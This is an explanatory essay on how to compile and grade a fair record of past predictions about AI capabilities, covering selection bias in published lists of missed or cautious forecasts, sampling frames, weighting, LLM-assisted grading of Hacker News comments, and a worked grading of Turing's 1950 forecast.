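# How to build a fair record of past predictions about AI capabilities

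## Why lists of failed AI predictions mislead

People have been predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) will do, and by when, since the field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. According to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of such forecasts, it took until 1997. Other predictions were too cautious. According to *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write simple sorting programs around 2026, but AI systems did so in 2021. A prediction is an overshoot if AI did less than predicted, or did it later, and an undershoot if AI did more, or did it sooner.

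Commentators often collect either overshoots or undershoots to argue about how much to trust today's forecasts. The company Keenable has published a list made up almost entirely of overshoots, and two researchers at the French Center for AI Safety have published a series of undershoots. Most of the individual entries are accurate, but the way they were selected makes the lists misleading.

### Deadlines that passed unmet

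Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) exists in several versions, one of which lists 23 predictions made between 1950 and 2025, one per person. To qualify, a prediction had to come from a named and notable person, make a claim that events could prove false, and have a deadline that passed unmet before August 28, 2026. The horizon, or time between a prediction and the date it refers to, varies widely. Alan Turing allowed fifty years for a machine to do well at his imitation game. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, allowed three to six months for AI to be writing 90 percent of code. Twenty-two of the 23 people set their deadlines too early.

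The other versions are skewed the same way. One has 29 people and puts the most recent decade first. Another has 44 statements from 30 people, because Keenable counts every separate commitment. Elon Musk fills six rows in that version, though the one-per-person rule would allow him at most one. He also fills three rows of a six-row version. Only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not play competent chess, then lost to a program in 1967. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the popular press to be reporting by 2020 that the era of deep learning (the technique behind current AI systems) was over.

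Most of the forty-two to two split follows from the entry rule. A missed deadline is an overshoot by definition, because somebody said that a thing would happen by a certain date and it didn't. Someone who errs the other way typically says that a thing is decades off, or impossible, and if it turns up early, no deadline has passed. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in a remark quoted by Planned Obsolescence, said he used to think that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. That prediction could not enter a list of expired deadlines for centuries. The list also leaves out dated predictions that come true too early. In 2021, forecasters in a contest expected AI to get about half the problems right on a hard mathematics test by 2025. A system did it in 2022, so the forecast was three years off but its deadline was met.

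Keenable was plainly willing to list pessimists, so their scarcity might mean a little. But Brooks was included because he happened to put a date on a pessimistic prediction, which few pessimists do, and Keenable calls Dreyfus an "instructive" counterexample, meaning that someone chose him to make a point.

The list also doesn't count all the predictions that would have been included if they had failed, so it can't be used to work out a failure rate. Forty-four misses would be a failure rate of 73 percent out of 60 predictions, but only about 4 percent out of 1,000. Keenable says in its notes that "all" means everything found and kept in one pass of research, and it warns that its 23-row version is a sample and "not a census".

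The number is missing because of how the company makes such pages. According to the footer of the six-row version, Keenable processed 5,747 web pages in eight minutes and twelve seconds, which doesn't help in counting predictions. Gusev, Petri and Styskin describe the tool in *SELECT the tail FROM the web*. A user, or an AI agent acting for one, specifies a slice of the web and the columns wanted, and a language model filters the pages and extracts the rows. They argue that an agent needs to see both what worked and what didn't. A search for missed deadlines returns only failures, however thorough it is. If notable people had been right nine times out of ten since 1950, the same search would still have produced a page much like this one.

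Some of the material came from a list that has no label for predictions that came true. Keenable cites this list, Boys Who Cried AI, for the outcome of Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists. Every entry is either "open" or "closed", and every closed entry has a note headed "Why incorrect".

### Experts who expected too little

The series of predictions that were too low comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety. Its section on unpredictability begins with the claim that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". The evidence that follows is mostly benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems, such as MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) or MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects).

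Grey and Segerie list their cases by date. Forecasters in a 2021 contest set their expectations for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks far too low. By their account, a follow-up contest in 2022 had the same result, as did a survey of researchers that year, a few months before ChatGPT came out. In December 2024 an OpenAI system scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, where they give the previous best as 5 percent. The same system raised the record on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, from 2 percent to 25.

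All of this happened between 2021 and 2025, well short of "over a decade". The Planned Obsolescence blog post from which Grey and Segerie took much of this material also covers the 2016 survey, and judges the experts "reasonably well-calibrated" overall. Language and programming had moved faster than they expected, while game-playing and robotics had moved slower. Grey and Segerie leave out that survey, which contains the only cases in the post where experts had forecast faster progress than occurred.

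Grey and Segerie's handling of the follow-up contest is harder to defend. They cite its results as a further case of underestimation. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the contest, had also registered his own forecasts. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had thought a higher score somewhat more likely than a lower one. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he wrote, "I slightly overestimated progress on MATH". He modestly underestimated MMLU, and one group of paid forecasters missed badly on it. But he concluded that the experts had done well that year, and better than the generalists, reversing his impression from the year before. Grey and Segerie report that older impression, that experts had done even worse than forecasters, as if it applied to the new round.

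In the ARC-AGI and FrontierMath cases, Grey and Segerie write that slow progress had led "many" to expect a long wait, but they cite no forecast. A sudden jump in a score shows that a prediction failed only if someone had predicted something else.

They wanted governments and companies to prepare for AI arriving earlier than expected. A few well-documented surprises are enough for that purpose, without a full tally, because planners have to allow for the bad case even if it is uncommon. But "consistently" is a claim about how often experts err and in which direction. A passage that collects cases of faster-than-expected progress cannot support that claim, just as a list of predictions that missed their deadlines could not support the opposite one.

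### What exactly failed

Lists like these also mix predictions about capabilities, products and effects. A capability is something a system can do, at least under test conditions. A product is something people can buy or use. An effect is a change in the wider world, such as in the number of jobs in a profession or in how much the profession produces.

Hinton's 2016 forecast shows how easily a claim about what AI can do gets confused with a claim about its effects. He advised people to stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The forecast is about a capability, but the advice only makes sense if an effect on jobs follows. Keenable, in its six-row version, grades the forecast by quoting a writer who observed nine years later that no radiologist had lost a job to AI. Boys Who Cried AI marks it wrong because the number of practicing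 radiologists in the United States has grown. These observations about jobs are strong evidence against the advice, but they have almost no bearing on whether the software could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021. To decide that, a grader would need studies of diagnostic accuracy.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same distinction about his own predictions. Boys Who Cried AI quotes him admitting in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He thought he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic impact.

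One reason to expect such a gap is that the outside world may limit how quickly AI can develop. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, covers this idea of Narayanan's. A self-driving car or travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its makers can fix it, which takes time, and customers may not want to be the ones it fails on. Products can also launch incomplete. Musk promised that Tesla would start a taxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with nobody in the car. According to Keenable, the service started that day, but with safety drivers aboard.

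The two collections overlap less than they seem to. Keenable describes the misses of the last ten years as clustering around cars, jobs, AI agents and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across most intellectual work). Most of those are products or effects, while Grey and Segerie's cases are nearly all capabilities measured on tests. Systems may well have been passing tests earlier than people expected and coming into use on roads and in offices later, in which case both collections are right and neither refutes the other.

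### What people use the lists for

People most often use lists of overoptimistic AI predictions to discount short timelines, meaning forecasts that very powerful AI is only a few years away. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) described the argument as he had encountered it: people have repeatedly overhyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic. After checking the original sources, he was less sure of the premise. He thought hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Marvin Minsky, for example, denied telling a magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The six-row table at Keenable opens with that quotation and doesn't mention the denial. Nearly three quarters of the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 expected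 human-level machines to take more than twenty years.

More recent predictions that proved too optimistic are used for the same purpose. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport moves from the failure of AI agents to arrive as promised to the hope that in 2026 people will care less about what others believe. *Boys Who Cried AI* is milder. It disclaims both "ridicule" and "vindication", and its stated aim is to help readers see present forecasts in context, since forecasts influence research funding and policy.

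People cite predictions that underestimated AI to argue against skeptics and against anyone who thinks there is plenty of time. Grey and Segerie use their examples to argue that safety work and regulation will keep arriving late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, reviewed the claims of one prominent critic of the industry. One was a 2024 description of Meta as a dying company, which Luu compared with the company's revenue growth of 22 percent both that year and the next.

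### What a fair record would need

Either kind of argument needs a record of right and wrong predictions, collected and graded by rules fixed in advance. Each settled prediction in the record came true, overshot or undershot. The share of all settled predictions that overshot measures how common hype is. Comparing the number that overshot with the number that undershot, collected under the same rule, shows which way forecasters lean. Keenable supplies some overshoots and two undershoots, and Grey and Segerie supply some undershoots, but neither source includes the predictions that came true.

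The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The score comes from one group of forecasters grading their own predictions, so it can't represent experts in general. Still, a list of only the misses would contain 23 failed AI predictions, as many as the Keenable version with one row per person, and would leave out that the same forecasters were fully right 48 percent of the time.

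A list that counts hits as well as misses can still mislead if its predictions are poorly chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had recorded one hit and four misses by September 2026, with six other predictions still open. But it logs the "loudest" public predictions, which may well be bolder than ordinary ones. A better starting point is a set of questions written before the answers were known, such as the 111 AI questions discussed in Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023.

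Each entry in a fair record would need the prediction's exact wording, date and time horizon, and a note of whether it concerns a capability, a product or an effect. It would also need agreed criteria for deciding whether the predicted event happened. These would have to suit the claim, so that nobody grades a forecast about reading scans by counting radiologists. The record would have to mark unresolved predictions as open. It would also have to include predictions that something will not happen and forecasts that give a number or a range of dates, because a bare "this will happen by 2027" can only be wrong by overestimating progress.

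To justify discounting short timelines, a record of past predictions would have to show that forecasts of the same kind, over similar horizons, were usually too early, and by how much. How late a prediction came true may matter more than whether it missed its deadline. Todd thinks that readers would have done pretty well if they had expected what company leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. A list of missed deadlines would count most of those promises as failures. To justify discounting the skeptics, the record would have to show how often AI did what they had said it wouldn't, which means also counting the times they were right. Those are easy to miss because there is no event to report when a skeptic is right.

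## Choosing which predictions to record

Many skeptics never made a public prediction about AI, which makes it hard to count how often skeptics were right. A belief reaches a list only if the person states it, someone publishes it, a later writer remembers it, and a compiler thinks it worth recording. Optimists' and pessimists' beliefs don't pass through these steps at the same rate, which distorts the list. A compiler can reduce this distortion by drawing entries from a defined set of predictions, called a sampling frame, such as every answer to one survey.

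### How a belief gets onto a list

The sorting begins when people choose a career. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly has more reason to work on it, and someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to work on AGI in particular. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research project on when human-level AI might arrive, looked for this effect in a collection of public predictions. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. Of the 41 statements in the collection made in 2000 or later, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers.

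A record that takes its expert predictions only from people working on AGI will contain earlier dates than one that covers the whole field, and so a different mix of predictions that were too early and too late. The earlier dates don't prove that the AGI researchers were wrong, since they may have known something that the others didn't, as AI Impacts concedes.

People decide whether to offer a date at all. The researcher Anders Sandberg suspected that "the pessimists don't make predictions", because they think a technology is impossible or irrelevant, or expect it to take so long that they are too unsure to give a date. He was responding to *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post collected 273 predictions about meat grown from animal cells, mostly from companies in the business and a handful of researchers. By January 2022, 90 predictions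 about when the meat would be on sale had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 all overestimated how much would be on sale.

The compiler warned that the sample was probably not representative, and Sandberg's remark suggests one reason. People who thought cultured meat would never reach the shops had no launch date to announce. The most pessimistic entries in the collection are a few statements that a product was "at least" some years away. The compiler graded three of these as correct on a literal reading, so even the cautious predictions are recorded only as correct.

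Publishing also favors predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives an example in which ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it because it will have shaped the world they are describing, while the other five have no reason to bring it up. Even a collector who reads all ten books in full will find only five predictions, with a median in the 2020s, although the median belief among the ten writers is about 2050.

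AI Impacts gives other reasons. People worry more about events that are close, so they write more about them, and publishers probably prefer alarming claims. People also tend to state opinions that they think others don't share. That last habit should lead people to publish extremely long and extremely short predictions and leave out those in between.

A prediction can only be counted as failed once its deadline has passed, so a collection of failed predictions tends to overrepresent short deadlines. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts human-level AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, along with two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions are then half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions made. AI Impacts' *Similarity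 Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses a scenario like this against Armstrong and Sotala, who had argued that because failed predictions resembled predictions as a whole, recent ones were probably flawed in similar ways.

Compilers can add bias by recording only one side of a disagreement. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early version of the collection that AI Impacts used had an entry for Kurzweil, who said yes, but none for Kapor, who said no. The same collection had several estimates of 70 years from a group whose members had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The compilers had entered the first answer as a prediction and ignored the other two, so the recorded estimate depended mostly on the number in the question.

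AI Impacts tried to measure the combined effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. Surveys reach people who would never have written a book about AI, and they usually agree to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, first collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes seven such comparisons. In three of them, the survey median was 7, 11 and 23 years later than the median of comparable statements. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the expected range. AI Impacts very roughly estimated the difference at less than a decade.

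An older poll shows a wider gap. In the early 1970s Donald Michie asked 63 experts how long adult-level machine intelligence would take. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that one expert answered ten years, 16 answered twenty, 20 answered fifty and 26 answered more than fifty. The six public statements from before 1980 in the AI Impacts collection all gave fewer than 30 years. Michie's poll seems to have offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, so the median is hard to place, but a historian with only the six statements would think the field had been far more confident than it was.

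All these comparisons concern predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, often decades ahead. The same filters may be weaker or stronger for predictions about next year's test scores. The comparisons also show that public predictions give earlier dates than private ones, but not which are more accurate. If human-level AI arrives sooner than either group expected, the public predictions will have been closer.

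### What uneven memory does to the count

A list of remembered predictions can look one-sided even if forecasters erred equally often in each direction. Suppose people make 1,000 forecasts, of which 400 overshoot, 400 undershoot and 200 are right. Later writers remember each overshoot with probability 0.10 and each undershoot with probability 0.01, perhaps because a missed deadline makes a better story. A list of the remembered errors would then have about 40 overshoots and 4 undershoots, so about 91 percent of them would be overshoots.

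If the compiler knows those probabilities, the repair is simple. Each entry gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of inclusion, a method that statisticians call inverse-probability weighting:

- Overshoots: 40 × (1 ÷ 0.10) = 400
- Undershoots: 4 × (1 ÷ 0.01) = 400

Each surviving undershoot stands for itself and 99 others that everyone forgot.

The repaired figures are uncertain. Four is only the average number of undershoots that would survive. Chance could easily leave two or six, and the estimate would then be 200 or 600. A wrong guess about the probabilities causes similar errors. If the compiler believes that writers remember undershoots with probability 0.02, the weighted total falls to 200, and forecasters seem to overshoot twice as often as they undershoot. Weighting also can't correct for forecasts that have no chance of being recorded. If writers never mention the 200 correct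 forecasts, the compiler can recover the fact that overshoots and undershoots were equally common, but not that 40 percent of all forecasts overshot.

How much selection skews the split between overshoots and undershoots depends only on how many times as likely one is to be recorded as the other. Keenable's list of 42 overshoots and two undershoots would be consistent with forecasters who overshot and undershot equally often if overshoots were 21 times as likely to get onto it. If overshoots were five times as likely, forecasters would have overshot about four times as often as they undershot. The list contains no evidence about which ratio is closer to the truth.

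The probability that a forecast is remembered is rarely known, because measuring it depends on finding the forgotten forecasts too. Finding out that writers remember one undershoot in a hundred requires counting the other 99, and anyone who had counted them would not need the list of remembered forecasts. The largest counts cover only public predictions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) repeats an AI Impacts figure of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI as of 2018, "of varying levels of quality". The chance of being remembered also varies with the speaker's fame, how bold the claim was and how it turned out.

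A compiler could estimate how many predictions exist by comparing two lists and counting the predictions that appear on both, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting those caught both times. This works only if the lists are independent, and lists of AI predictions usually aren't, because their compilers read each other's work and favor the same famous quotations. The dependable way to know a prediction's chance of inclusion is to set it in advance by drawing at random from a defined set.

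### What each sampling frame misses

| Sampling frame | What it brings in | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed panel that answers the same questions | People who would never volunteer a forecast, including those who expect little | Topics that the organizers didn't think of, people who decline or drop out, and all the years before the panel began |
| Every claim in one author's output | The hits and the forgotten misses alike | Everyone else, and whatever the author thought but didn't write |
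| Every forecast on a platform | Dated probabilities on questions with criteria written beforehand | Outcomes that seemed too certain to be worth a question |
| All comments in a dated archive | Offhand remarks by people who aren't famous | People who don't post there, and subjects that didn't interest those who do |
| A random draw from a text corpus | Documents with a known chance of inclusion | Unpublished views; and because forecasts are rare, a small draw may contain almost none |

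Panels are the best way to record the views of people who expect little progress in AI and may otherwise make no public prediction. Everyone on a panel gets the same questions, so someone who expects nothing to happen has to say so, and that answer counts as much as any other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, started a panel in June 2025. By the time of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its members had answered three rounds of questions, and the experts had spent a median of 44 minutes on each round.

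The organizers still decide who counts as an expert. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a round on AI in science, included 277 experts. About a third worked at policy think tanks, and the rest were split almost evenly among computer science, industry and economics. A panel with fewer policy researchers and more engineers might have a different median. The round also included 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, people who had been accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that groups of skilled forecasters earned their reputations on near-term current events, and that their skill may not carry over to distant and unprecedented ones. The members of one such group, Samotsvety, are also particularly interested in AI, so a similar selection effect applies to them.

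Publishing each group's answers separately lets readers see how the mix of groups affects the overall result. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) did this when they asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about AI and the American economy. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, with economic growth of about 2.5 percent a year. On those questions, the choice of group would have made little difference to the median.

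Another solution is to define the frame by an objective fact about its members. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a 2023 survey in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned people who had published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Because the frame was a list of authors, the team could check whether those who replied differed from those who didn't, which is impossible with a collection of quotations. Results can also look different when respondents don't choose their own topics. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six milestones that experts in a similar 2016 survey had expected too early and six they had expected too late.

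A panel needs years to become useful as a record. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did not repeat a question from its first round until its eighth. The panel has no predictions from before 2025.

A record of everything one author has predicted includes older predictions and the misses that the author would rather forget. For example, davegoldblatt (2026) extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts by the AI skeptic Gary Marcus. Such a record is complete only if the compiler takes every claim. Luu's review of Ed Zitron, by contrast, covers only selected claims. Even a complete record reflects the author's choice of what to predict. According to the State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), most of its own forecasts concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so its score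 measures how well its writers predict such events.

Platforms such as Metaculus, where members put probabilities on questions about the future, already attach dates and criteria to their questions, but their choice of questions leaves gaps. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the instructions that its researchers gave an AI model for screening tournament questions. Under these instructions, a good question has "high entropy", meaning that its answer isn't almost certainly true or false. This makes sense for a tournament, because a question with an obvious answer can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. But if everyone in a field is sure that AI won't do something next year, the question looks worthless and nobody asks it. If AI does it anyway, the field's worst underestimate will be missing from the record. The record will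 also leave out anything that everyone was sure would happen but didn't.

Researchers who reuse platform data often trim it further. The dataset *FOReCAst* (2025) keeps only Metaculus questions with a definite outcome and at least 100 forecasts, which removes ambiguous questions and those that few members cared about. Some filtering happens before predictions reach a platform. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the LessWrong member jessicata listed other people's forecasts by hand. One reader found the list more interesting than a prediction market's, perhaps because it wasn't limited to claims that had reached a market.

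Drawing documents at random from newspapers, blogs or transcripts avoids both problems but takes a lot of work. If one document in 200 contains a forecast clear enough to grade, a draw of 10,000 documents yields about 50. To save time, the compiler can draw one in ten of the articles about AI and one in a thousand of the rest, then weight the entries by 10 and 1,000. Weighting is valid here because the compiler chose the sampling probabilities. Searching for phrases like "by 2030" would also save time, but it would bring back the bias toward people who give dates.

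### Grading a month of Hacker News

Language models can now make it affordable to read everything in an archive. In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested this on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers and startup founders. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) describes downloading the 30 front-page articles for each day of December 2015, with their comments. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking model research what had happened since each of the 930 discussions, name the most prescient and most wrong comments, and grade individual commenters. The run took about an hour and cost about $58, or six cents a discussion. At that price, processing the 10,000 documents in the random draw above would cost around $600.

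The archive is a very good source to sample predictions from. The comments are dated, the commenters weren't writing for posterity, and the project chose discussions by their tenth anniversary, which has nothing to do with whether anyone turned out to be right. The archive does leave out stories that never reached the front page. But the instructions let the model choose which commenters to grade, so selection within each discussion still depended on a judgment of what was notable, made by a model instead of a human compiler.

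The grades are a poor guide to forecasting skill. In the Hacker News thread about the project, Karpathy agreed that the model was too willing to grade comments that predicted nothing. One commenter received an A for accurately describing American bombing tactics in the Second World War, and another received a C with the note "no visible prediction". Karpathy also noticed that the model recognized many usernames and seemed somewhat biased as a result.

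Readers who went back to the original comments found further errors. The model gave a C- to someone who had written in 2015 that the programming language Swift "could become a serious Javascript competitor". A reader posting as karmickoala pointed out that the full comment expressed enthusiasm, and doubted its author would have called it a prediction. Other readers objected that the model rewarded people for agreeing with what is now the common view. A comment that restated the 2015 consensus could earn an A if that consensus had held.

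*Hall of Fame* (Karpathy, 2025) ranks commenters by average grade, and the person in sixth place has only three grades, two of them from the same day. With so few grades, a high average may be luck.

Most of these faults come from having the model do everything at once. A compiler could remove the usernames, have the model extract every sentence that makes a claim about the future without giving it information about what happened later, and then grade the extracts in a separate step. The model would still have learned about much of the past decade in training, so a person would need to check a random sample of the sentences it left out.

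### One entry per person or per statement

The same archive can support different conclusions depending on what counts as an entry. Suppose nine people make one prediction each and six come true, while a tenth person makes eleven predictions, all wrong. The success rate is 30 percent if each prediction is an entry and 60 percent if each person is. The first figure is better for deciding how far to trust predictions in the news, because readers encountered all eleven wrong ones. The second is better for judging how good the people in a field are at forecasting.

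A record with one entry per person needs a rule for choosing the entry. Keenable picks a "representative" failure for each person, which leaves the choice to the compiler. Taking the earliest entry or drawing one at random would remove that discretion. A record of failures can also misrepresent someone by omitting their successes. The chess player David Levy won a famous bet that ran until 1978, then lost later extensions of it. Keenable notes that he is on its longer list because of the extensions.

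AI Impacts removed predictions from its collection if they came within ten years of another by the same person. It also removed duplicates, survey summaries and some entries that weren't about general AI. This cut the collection from 95 entries to 65. The median predicted date stayed at 2030, but the average moved from 2040 to 2046 because a few distant dates affected it more once there were fewer entries.

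Counting all of a person's forecasts within ten years as one suits forecasts of human-level AI, which people tend to revise slowly. It would be wrong for someone who says every January that driverless cars will arrive that year, because it would reduce ten failures to one. A fair record can keep every statement and sort the repeats by type. A reprinted interview is a copy and shouldn't count again. If a person gives a new date, or repeats the old forecast after learning more, that is a new prediction and should have its own entry, linked to the earlier one.

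The compiler can calculate each person's success rate and average those rates, so that people who made many predictions don't dominate the result. Reporting this average beside the overall success rate for all statements takes almost no extra work. A large difference means that a few prolific people are driving the overall rate. Eleven errors by one person are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they mostly reflect that person's habits.

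### Drawing equally from optimists and skeptics

Choosing equal numbers of known optimists and known skeptics guarantees that both sides appear, but it also partly determines the result in advance. Suppose 1,000 forecasters each make one prediction, and 300 are optimists, 100 are skeptics and 600 are in between. Sixty percent of the optimists overshoot, sixty percent of the skeptics undershoot, and everyone else in those two groups is right. Of the 600 in the middle, 60 err in each direction. The whole field then has 240 overshoots and 120 undershoots, a ratio of two to one, but a sample with equal numbers of optimists and skeptics would have about as many overshoots as undershoots.

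A compiler who draws 50 optimists and 50 skeptics will find about 30 overshoots and 30 undershoots. The split is even because the compiler drew equally from both camps, although optimists were three times as common. A compiler who knows the size of each camp can partly correct this by weighting. Each sampled optimist then represents six people and each skeptic two, which gives 180 overshoots and 60 undershoots. But this three-to-one ratio overstates the share of overshoots, because the sample contains nobody from the middle.

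Choosing from the extremes also exaggerates disagreement. One project brought together forecasters who were skeptical of AI risk and others who were worried about it. The skeptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12 percent, and the worried group put it at 20 percent. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten thought the gap was mostly a result of picking the most skeptical and most worried people available. Picking them made sense for the project, which aimed to understand why such people disagree, but the gap doesn't measure how divided forecasters are in general.

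Drawing equally from the two camps helps compare them, as long as the compiler never combines their results. Each person's label has to come from statements made before the outcomes were known. Otherwise the well-known skeptics will include many who became well known for being badly wrong, which brings back the bias toward memorable predictions that the equal draw was meant to correct.

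## Turning a statement into an entry that can be graded

Two people who grade the same forecast should reach the same verdict, but many statements about AI are too vague for that. Speakers leave out dates, use words like "substantially", and describe current systems in ways that listeners mistake for predictions. The compiler therefore has to rewrite each chosen statement as an entry with fixed fields.

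Alan Turing's best-known forecast is a good first example because he put numbers on most of it. It concerns his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then says which is which. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that "in about fifty years' time it will be possible" to program a computer to play so well that, after five minutes of questions, the average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of telling the two apart.

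| Field | Why the grader needs it | Turing's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words and context | A paraphrase can change a claim's tense or strength | One sentence in section 6 of the paper, just before a second forecast about public opinion |
| Speaker | People often pass on forecasts that they don't share | Turing, giving his own belief |
| Date | The horizon starts here | October 1950 |
| Original source | Copies pick up mistakes | The journal *Mind*, volume 59, number 236 |
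| Event predicted | Graders must all look for the same thing | Interrogators are right at most 70 percent of the time |
| Deadline | Without one, nobody can say when the forecast has failed | "About fifty years", so around 2000 |
| Conditions | If they don't hold, the forecast is void, not wrong | A digital computer storing about 10⁹ bits; typed messages; average interrogators; five minutes |
| Stated confidence | Scoring depends on it | "I believe", with no number |
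| Grader's reading, fixed before checking the outcome | Doubtful words otherwise bend toward whatever happened | Strict: a test by 2000 meets every condition. Lenient: by 2010, with a computer of any size |

An entry can get even the speaker and the date wrong. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider gave 1980 as the earliest date when machines alone might do much thinking of military value, but in the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he credits the estimate to a group studying research for the Air Force. His own guess about how long people and computers would go on working as partners ranged from 10 to 500 years.

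Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years appeared in print in 1958, but Simon had already made it in a talk in November 1957, so the ten years ended in November 1967. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes the forecast in full, including a condition that is easy to leave out, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A ban on computers would have voided the forecast.

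Anyone grading a forecast as famous as Turing's already knows roughly what happened. The next best thing to interpreting it without that knowledge is to write down a strict and a lenient reading before looking at particular tests, and to publish the grade under each.

### How Turing's forecast turned out

Turing expected a machine that could hold a convincing conversation to need a storage capacity of 10⁹. He defined storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which is its size in bits, so 10⁹ is 125 megabytes. That is about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day, which he put at about 165,000. A copy of his paper on a University of Miami website prints the figure as "109", because the exponent has dropped to the line. Anyone relying on the copy would think he expected the machine to need less than a thousandth of the Manchester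 computer's capacity. The copy also gives the journal volume as 49 instead of 59.

The 70 percent figure is the right threshold for grading the forecast, but writers often mistake it for the pass mark of the test. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) both point out that the figure belongs to the forecast, which is separate from the test. To pass the test, a machine would have to fool interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does.

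The fullest evidence comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Their interrogators typed to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, in 1,023 games. Some were undergraduates in San Diego, and others came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. Some of the language models had instructions to play a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others had little more than an instruction to seem human. A third study, with Prolific workers only, ran for 15 minutes. Jones and Bergen report how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, and subtracting that from 100 gives the share of correct answers that Turing's forecast concerns:

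| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 41% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 55% | 35% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 74% | 53% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% | not tested |
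| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 82% | 73% | 83% |

With the persona, interrogators in every group identified every model correctly well under 70 percent of the time. Without it, the grade for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa depends on who counts as an average interrogator. Prolific workers stayed within the 70 percent limit in Turing's forecast, while undergraduates slightly exceeded it, at 72 and 74 percent. The undergraduate figures come from only 65 and 53 games, too few to distinguish them from 70 percent. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have had an advantage because they could ask about things that everyone on their campus knows. Temtsin and colleagues note that Turing gave a little guidance in 1952, when he said that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines.

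Other experiments don't meet the conditions. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that converse by voice, and none passed as a person, but Turing had specified typed messages. Wellyanto and colleagues summarize an online game in which players facing a bot guessed correctly 60 percent of the time. They had only two minutes, and no human contestant to compare the bot with.

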